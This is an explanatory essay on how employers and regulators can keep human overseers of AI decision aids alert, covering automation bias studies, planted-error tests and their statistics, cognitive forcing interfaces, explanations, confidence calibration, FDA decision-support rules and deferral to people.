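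The training did not reduce errors of commission. Students had learned to watch for faults the aid failed to report, but they trusted its diagnoses as much as before. By contrast, an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found that students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

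A later experiment also supports this distinction. Its 45 participants trained on a similar simulation and took the test a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults were still very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. So a deployer that follows AESIA's two examples would probably improve its overseers' response to wrong proposals but leave them unprepared for missing alerts.

Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its later errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

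Students who saw the aid fail early lost trust in it and regained that trust after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over four half-hour blocks, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure. The session was too short to show whether they would keep checking as thoroughly through a year of mostly correct outputs.

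Eleven students followed the last wrong diagnosis, and six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all the readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a problem for employers that rely on logs, because a log of opened documents would look the same whether or not the overseer took anything in, whereas a planted error can reveal the difference.

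The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students followed the aid even after seeing it fail. Practice with failures still has better support than the general warnings discussed earlier, especially because the students in Bahner's comparison group had received such a warning.

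### How many planted errors a test needs

If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

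For 14 out of 20, this gives roughly 48% to 85%. The overseer may miss half of all errors or only about one in seven. More planted errors narrow the range, but slowly:

| Errors caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63–76% |

An employer often needs only to tell an adequate overseer from a poor one. It first has to decide what those words mean, which is a question about acceptable harm rather than statistics. Suppose it considers a detection rate of 80% adequate. If it accepts a 5% chance of failing an adequate overseer and a 5% chance of passing a poor one, it needs approximately this many errors:

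*n* ≈ [1.645 × (√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)]²

Here *p*₁ is the adequate rate and *p*₂ the poor one. The test needs about 25 errors if a poor overseer catches 50% of them, 54 if the rate is 60%, and 200 if it is 70%. For the 60% case, 60 errors with a pass mark of 43 would work well. An overseer who normally catches 60% would pass about 4% of the time, and one who normally catches 80% would fail about 4% of the time. With only 20 errors and a pass mark of 14, the weaker overseer would pass one time in four.

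These numbers are hard to reach at a realistic error rate. If 3% of cases contain a planted error, an overseer has to handle 2,000 cases to see 60 errors, which takes about 13 working weeks at 30 cases a day. Baggage screeners see many more cases, and those in the airport study were shown an average of 345 fictional items every six months.

Even so, Buser and colleagues found that TIP scores needed a lot of data to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.7 took between 93 and 189 fictional items per screener, depending on the half-year, and reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324. The number grew over time because most screeners' scores had risen towards the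 maximum, so they differed less from each other.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters as much as their number. In the covert tests, the odds of finding an item in the most complex category were about an eighth of the odds in the least complex category. An employer could therefore raise its overseers' results by planting easier errors. A pass mark means little unless each test contains a similar mix of easy and hard errors, preferably one that matches the mistakes the system really makes.

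As with disagreement sampling, an office with too few cases can pool its overseers' results. Ten people who each encounter 20 planted errors provide 200 observations.

### Objections to planted errors

AESIA restricts the forced error mode to test environments because a planted error could harm someone. If an official approves a deliberately wrong amount and the payment goes through, a family receives too little. Airports avoid this risk because the fictional gun exists only on the screen, and the software reveals straight away that it is fictional. A benefits office could similarly use fictitious applicants, since a wrong decision about them would affect nobody. Planting errors in real files is riskier because the software must restore the right output in time. AESIA's restriction makes sense for a device that sends doses to a patient. But a benefits office that can create fictitious files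 and keep them out of the payment system would lose useful evidence for little gain in safety.

Staff may also see planted errors as surveillance, with some reason, because TIP records each person's results. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The EU requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold. The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, says that recertification includes meeting TIP performance criteria where required.

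Some of the rules offer screeners protection in return. Under the UK version of the aviation regulation, screeners must receive the results of their six-monthly evaluation, and their employer must use the results to identify weaknesses and adapt their training. An employer that plants errors in AI outputs could adopt the same rule, tell staff about the practice in advance, and avoid disciplining anyone over a handful of misses. A score from 20 errors is too imprecise to justify dismissing someone. Overseers who fear the test, as Polish advisers feared the ministry's checks, may worry more about their score than about the people whose files they review.

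Another worry is that overseers will start to suspect correct outputs. They have some reason to if the employer plants errors in 3% of cases and the system itself is wrong in only 1%, because they then see about four times as many errors as the system makes. The students in the spacecraft simulations lowered their trust only in the function that had failed. Manzey and colleagues measured extra checking, which is not the same as rejecting correct diagnoses. The employer should still count how often overseers reject correct outputs. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study could not do this properly, because screeners stopped many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid, and the system supplied only total counts.

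Overseers may also learn to recognise the fakes. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners considered about a third of fictional images unrealistic. One remedy is to use prepared images of whole bags, which staff can inspect beforehand. The UK version of the regulation requires systems that use such images to have enough of them that a screener should not see the same one twice within 12 months. For AI systems, the best source of realistic errors is probably the system's own past mistakes, such as decisions that an office reversed on appeal. These also show overseers where the system tends to fail. However, they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so they may be easier to spot than the rest.

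The feedback can mislead. Screeners who see threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fictional item. An official who rejects a strange output and then reads "this was not a test" might likewise take the message as confirmation that the output was right. The employer could avoid this by wording the message as an instruction to investigate the case, or by giving feedback only after the official finishes the review. Airports also continue to run covert tests with real objects, which remind screeners that not every threat comes from the software.

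## Interfaces that make the overseer judge first

Planted errors show whether an overseer was paying attention, but only after the overseer has answered. Cognitive forcing uses an interface or procedure meant to make people think about a case before they rely on the AI's output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists examples including checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

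AI software can apply it in three main ways:

- The overseer records a decision, then sees the output and may change the decision.
- The software holds back the output for a fixed time.
- The software shows the output only if the overseer asks for it.

All three give the overseer a chance to form an independent opinion, but only the first requires one.

### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these designs in an online experiment with 199 people, none recruited as experts. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different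 ingredient.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of the three forcing designs, with the same explanation. In the waiting design, participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was "processing the image".

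| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance in the choice of ingredient by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. But participants who used them still did much worse on the meals that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that recording a first answer works better than a delay or a button.

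Forcing also failed to improve results overall. Judging by the published averages, this was because participants did worse with forcing when the AI was right. They found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those meals, compared with roughly 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. This loss of about five percentage points on three-quarters of the meals almost cancelled out the gain of 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

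Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A software maker that chooses its interface based on user preference could therefore choose the one that protects users least from automation bias.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among high scorers, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant, and their complete answers, including the replacement, did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong. High scorers, who benefited most, trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers rated both about equally.

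### Tests with physicians

Professionals have knowledge that the participants in the meal experiment lacked, so they might gain more from thinking first. The recent evidence is mixed. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The study varied how much thinking the advice left to the physicians, but did not require them to record a first answer.

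Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for four to six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five specialists had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient. The AI had done well on past patients overall but poorly on complex ones, and the researchers deliberately picked complex cases. Physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The researchers expected a warning against a treatment to make physicians who favoured it reconsider.

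| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid, even though the recommendation was often poor. They did not do significantly better or worse with any type of advice than with none. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, such as the suggested amount of fluid with different drugs. Some said that disagreeing with the AI had made them reconsider the patient. But several physicians who saw multiple options to consider were confused when these conflicted.

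The experiment counts against the assumption that vaguer advice makes people think harder about the patient. They may instead spend the effort working out what the advice means. But the result does not show that direct advice is generally safer. Physicians were about as likely to adopt the exact treatment recommended when it was poor as when it was good, which suggests some over-reliance.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence with others who used the AI throughout. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. The physicians who had judged first agreed with the AI more closely in the end, while the others kept more varied opinions. Closer agreement alone is not evidence of over-reliance, and the comparison is weak because it involved only five physicians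 in one group and six in the other, with all the trainees in the second group. It still shows that recording a first opinion does not guarantee an independent final one.

Advice that arrives before the decision can mislead. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians had software support while they were still working towards a diagnosis. They were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, although some of that gap may reflect harder cases. However, *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, reports that forcing has worsened automation bias in some research. Employers should therefore test forcing with their own staff and cases before introducing it.

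### Explanations as the alternative

Forcing designs make it harder for overseers to rely on an output without thinking, but they cause delay and irritation. Explanations are supposed to make the output easier to check, so the EDPS wants systems to give overseers a clear rationale for each decision. If this works, overseers can catch errors without those drawbacks.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations of AI recommendations with 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had scored each drug as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best) for each patient. The simulated system recommended a good drug twice as often as a poor one. It gave either no explanation, a meaningless one, four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly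 influenced the recommendation, or prescribing rules relevant to the patient.

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation, all explanations combined | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, meaningless explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, facts from the history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

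Wrong recommendations lowered scores significantly below the unaided level only when they came with facts from the patient's history. The types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether those facts did more harm than giving no explanation. But no type clearly protected clinicians. The facts probably look reassuring because they are true, even if they do not justify the drug. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, and to notice the error a clinician had to know why the drug is unsuitable for that condition.

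The clinicians also gained little from the system's good advice. They averaged 0.356 with or without its help, while the system alone would have scored 0.667. The experiment therefore shows under-reliance as well as over-reliance, and explanations solved neither problem.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used AI systems that were systematically wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. A standard AI raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations based on the chest X-ray. A biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference between the two biased-AI results (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2)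 was not significant.

These explanations did contain a clue. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The highlighting made these features easier to notice, but clinicians still had to recognise that they had nothing to do with the diagnosis and then diagnose the patient without the AI.

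Explanations may add little even when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the image areas behind its prediction. The second increase was not significant.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

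Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an output against the risk of being wrong. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five online experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in a fifth of the test mazes. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

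Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because checking a coloured line for a gap is much easier than solving the maze. When the AI instead described its route in words ("left, left, up"), people over-relied more than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

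The highlighting worked because it was quick to check and always exposed the error. An explanation of a credit score rarely exposes errors. It may accurately list low income and a recent move as the main factors without revealing that the income figure belongs to someone else. To catch that mistake, the loan officer needs to see the payslip next to the figure the system used. A provider that wants explanations to help should therefore show evidence that would look different if the output were wrong.

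For the same reason, forcing helps only if overseers can judge the case reasonably well on their own. An overseer who cannot read an MRI scan gains nothing by looking at it for another 30 seconds. In the meal experiment, participants working unaided found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so forcing could recover some of those correct answers.

### The costs of judging first

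The most obvious drawback is the extra time, but an early opinion can also be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues included the design with a button because of evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their initial idea. An overseer who has just written "reject" may anchor on that answer instead of the system's, and defend it against a correct recommendation to accept.

The benefit lost in this way can be large when the system is better than its overseers. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which AI outperformed most of 227 radiologists but did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the study, proposed letting the AI read cases alone when its confidence is high, and showing its advice on the others only when clinicians are unsure. That saves time, but it removes the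 overseer from the cases the AI reads alone. If lenders or employers in the EU did the same, those decisions could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Giving the AI the overseer's first answer creates another risk. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a chatbot received the details of a case, then asked whether the clinician wanted to share an assessment before it began its own analysis. As the title indicates, such input can lead the AI to give bad advice as well as good. The overseer may then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Software that asks for a first answer should withhold it from the model until the model has produced its output.

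Overseers can also get around forcing by entering the same first answer every time, answering emails during the delay, or pressing the button before reading the file. In the meal experiment, the researchers excluded 49 of 260 participants for picking an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. An employer cannot exclude overseers from its results in this way, but it can look for first answers that are always identical or that arrive within seconds.

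Genuine first answers also show directly how often the output changes an overseer's mind. The Dutch data protection authority suggests that overseers decide some cases without the algorithm, which would provide the same information without slowing down every case.

### Minutes added and errors avoided

Whether forcing is worth the time depends mainly on how often the system is wrong. If *t* is the time added per case, *e* the share of outputs that are wrong, and *r* the reduction in the over-reliance rate:

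time per error avoided = *t* / (*e* × *r*)

Suppose an office reviews 1,000 outputs a month, 5% of them wrong. Its overseers accept 64% of the wrong outputs, and forcing lowers this to 48%, as in the meal experiment, so *r* is 0.16. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, which the example uses as a rough time for an independent first judgement. The example also assumes that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right decision. The table compares this office with one whose system is wrong more often, and with one that uses forcing only for the 200 riskiest cases.

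| | Extra time | Errors avoided | Time per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, 50 wrong outputs | 29.4 hours | 8 | 3.7 hours |
| All 1,000 cases, 250 wrong outputs | 29.4 hours | 40 | 44 minutes |
| The riskiest 200 cases, 30 wrong outputs | 5.9 hours | 4.8 | 1.2 hours |

A hospital would probably spend 3.7 hours to avoid missing a cancer, but a company checking expense claims would not spend that long to recover 20 euros. Making overseers judge first only in risky cases keeps 60% of the benefit and takes 20% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues recommend something similar. It is hard to know which cases are risky, though, and the system's own confidence is a useful guide only if it is reliable.

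These figures leave out correct outputs that overseers newly reject. If *u* is the increase in the under-reliance rate, forcing reduces the total number of errors only when:

*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *u*

In the first office, forcing prevents eight errors but could cause new ones on 950 correct outputs. If both kinds of error are equally serious, it does more harm than good when overseers reject an additional 0.9% of those outputs. A rise of five percentage points, about the size of the loss in the meal experiment, would create roughly 48 new errors. In the second office, the break-even point is a rise of about 5.3 points. Forcing therefore suits unreliable systems much better than reliable ones, unless accepting a wrong output is far more harmful than rejecting a right one.

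### The US rule on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the legal status of some medical software depend on whether the user can check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress exempted certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so this software does not need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, explains that software must meet four statutory criteria to qualify.

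To meet the first three criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as test results or clinical guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To meet the fourth, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. AI that reads mammograms or MRI scans fails the first criterion, even if it explains its recommendations well.

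The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on the exemption, recommends what a developer should provide to meet the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients, the required data, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm, all in plain language. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as missing test results. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid information overload, and notes that some developers may need to test usability.

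The FDA says automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and considers it stronger in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a medical device, whatever its interface shows. For example, a tool that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, while one that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt.

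This treatment of urgency comes partly from the 2026 revision. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January and issued the current version on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved urgent decisions from the third criterion, on supporting a professional's decision, to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider both urgency and the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can review a recommendation independently.

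The new position makes more sense, because software for urgent decisions can support a doctor's judgment and still leave the doctor no time to check its advice. Covington notes, though, that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The examples in the guidance are fairly clear, such as chronic back pain versus acute back pain after an injury, but they give less help to a developer whose software advises on treatment for the next day or two.

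The FDA also distinguishes between options and directives. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, can meet the third criterion, while a single specific output generally does not. If only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that meets the other criteria. The sepsis experiment gives little support to this preference for lists, since physicians did no better with several options than with one recommendation, though a list still seems a sensible way to leave the decision to the doctor.

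The fourth criterion also does not require anyone to judge first. It concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can meet it with information that doctors rarely read, some of which may be in the labelling rather than on the screen. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians were shown explanations that revealed the AI's mistakes, but most of the loss in their accuracy remained.

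## Displays of the system's confidence

If overseers judge first only in risky cases, an employer needs a way to find those cases, and the obvious one is to use the system's own confidence. The EDPS wants systems to show confidence scores so that overseers can tell how reliable an output is. A confidence score is an estimate, usually a percentage, of how likely an output is to be right. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of all outputs that are right, and from a risk score, which describes the person. For example, a lending system that predicts a 30% chance of default could also report 70% confidence that the customer will repay. An overseer who confuses the two numbers will misread the case.

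### What makes a score useful

Overseers need to be able to take the score at face value. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90% confidence should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, define as a weighted average. An evaluator sorts *n* outputs into groups by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of its outputs that are right:

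ECE = sum over all groups of (outputs in the group / *n*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here is an example with 200 outputs:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Gap | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, is 0.075. All of it comes from the outputs shown at 90% confidence, which an overseer is least likely to check. An overseer who accepts all 100 of these outputs would expect to let 10 errors through, but lets 25 through.

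Besides having a low ECE, a useful score has to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every output has an ECE of zero, but its score doesn't help overseers choose which outputs to check.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to match how often the system was right in past data, without reversing their order. This cut the expected calibration error of a rain-forecasting model from 0.089 to 0.008 and left its accuracy almost unchanged at just under 80%.

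### How people respond to scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to use it or the AI's. Those who saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, which is what such scores are meant to encourage.

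Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores gave final answers that were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Participants could tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but their own answer was usually no better.

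Correcting the scores may not change much either. Nizri and colleagues showed forecasts to 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and predictions of repayment to 175 people acting as loan officers. Recalibrating the model affected neither how much participants trusted it nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the software displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. A provider would have trouble defending such a display to overseers, who could find from their own records that the system is right less often than displayed.

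Confidence scores that are clearly miscalibrated affect decisions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers varied only the AI's average stated confidence.

| | Confidence 60% | Confidence 70% | Confidence 80% |
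|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Participants who noticed the mismatch | 29% | – | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit, and most participants saw nothing wrong with the scores. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters of participants then recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

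With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a biased confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right, with only its confidence score to go on. Participants with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. All participants found out immediately after each answer whether they were right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether approving a loan was right, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

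Other results are more favourable to confidence displays. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that a confidence display led people to follow an AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance improved diagnoses more with confidence scores than without. The ratings shown in the second Pakistani trial may also have helped its physicians.

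### Uncertainty expressed in words

Language models can express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *U-Lens* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such phrases affected people's trust, their agreement with the model and how well they did the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) cite work by Kim and colleagues as a sign that words may help people judge an AI's reliability better than numbers do.

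Words are less precise, however. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) concerns how language models and people differ in expressing uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model should use similar expressions for similarly likely events, and notes that languages vary greatly in how they express uncertainty. A provider that tests its phrases in English therefore can't assume that Polish or Italian overseers will understand the translations the same way.

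An employer can test a word such as "probably" much as it would test a numerical confidence score. It could collect the outputs that contain the word, calculate what percentage were right, and ask overseers what percentage they think the word means. If overseers take it to mean 80% and 55% of the outputs were right, the word overstates the system's reliability by 25 percentage points.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it every time and receive a high confidence score.

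### Comparing the system with the overseer

A confidence score of 60% is a reason to reject an output only if the overseer would do better without it. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) therefore proposes estimating, for each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. The software could show both estimates side by side. Or, when the person is more likely to be right, it could prompt them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, or leave the recommendation out.

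This requires a good estimate of the overseer's accuracy, and the simplest way to get one, asking overseers how confident they feel, is unreliable. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also about 80%, while participants on their own were right about 64% of the time. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and remained closer to it afterwards, but their accuracy did not change.

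This shift towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants, because 201 of the 270 were already too confident in the second stage but still less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, but this link disappeared once they had worked with the AI. Immediate feedback weakened the shift. The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the change.

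Asking overseers to state their confidence before they see the AI's would not solve this, because the participants did that too. An employer would do better to measure how often each overseer is right on cases decided without the system. This requires many cases with reliable answers for each type of decision, so it is more practical for tasks like reading scans than for hiring.

### Why a good display can still fail

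Overseers can use a warning only if they know something that the system does not. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to detect reliably in this study. Experts might well have improved accuracy more.

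Systems can also report high confidence in wrong answers. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 students answered logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Students who saw its probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. In a separate experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles, the probabilities came from a different model and were spread more evenly across the options. The group that saw them had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but its lead over the other groups that had AI help was not significant.

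People may also ignore a low score, as clinicians in the knee MRI experiment seem to have done despite a warning.

Calibration can also get worse when the mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 insurance claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 honest claims. Half of its flags are right, so a displayed confidence of 50% is accurate. If the number of fraudulent claims per 1,000 falls to 50 and the system's error rates don't change, it flags 45 fraudulent claims and 95 honest ones. Only 32% of its flags are now right, but the screen still shows 50%.

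### Withholding the output or sending the case to a person

When its confidence is low, software can withhold its recommendation rather than just display the score, so that the overseer decides the case unaided. Overseers still decide every case under this approach. Under another, which researchers call deferral, the software decides high-confidence cases itself and sends only uncertain ones to a person.

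Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested deferral on 1,918 AI-written sentences. An AI fact-checker and members of the public judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several people otherwise.

| | AI alone | People alone | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
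| The 280 sentences with low confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Deferral worked here because the scores were fairly well calibrated and people did better than the AI where it was unsure. Only about 15% of the sentences needed human review. But the published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in high-confidence sentences, so more than half of its mistakes would never have reached a person.

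Jain and colleagues also tested what to show the people who receive the uncertain cases. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict and the AI's confidence in it did significantly worse than people without help. Showing only search results and quotations worked better. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Deferring uncertain cases to people who had this help gave an accuracy of 91.3%. In a later round with more practised participants, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made participants less accurate.

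These results support withholding the verdict in uncertain cases while still showing the evidence. Withholding also helped in the simulation with the knee scans, but only slightly.

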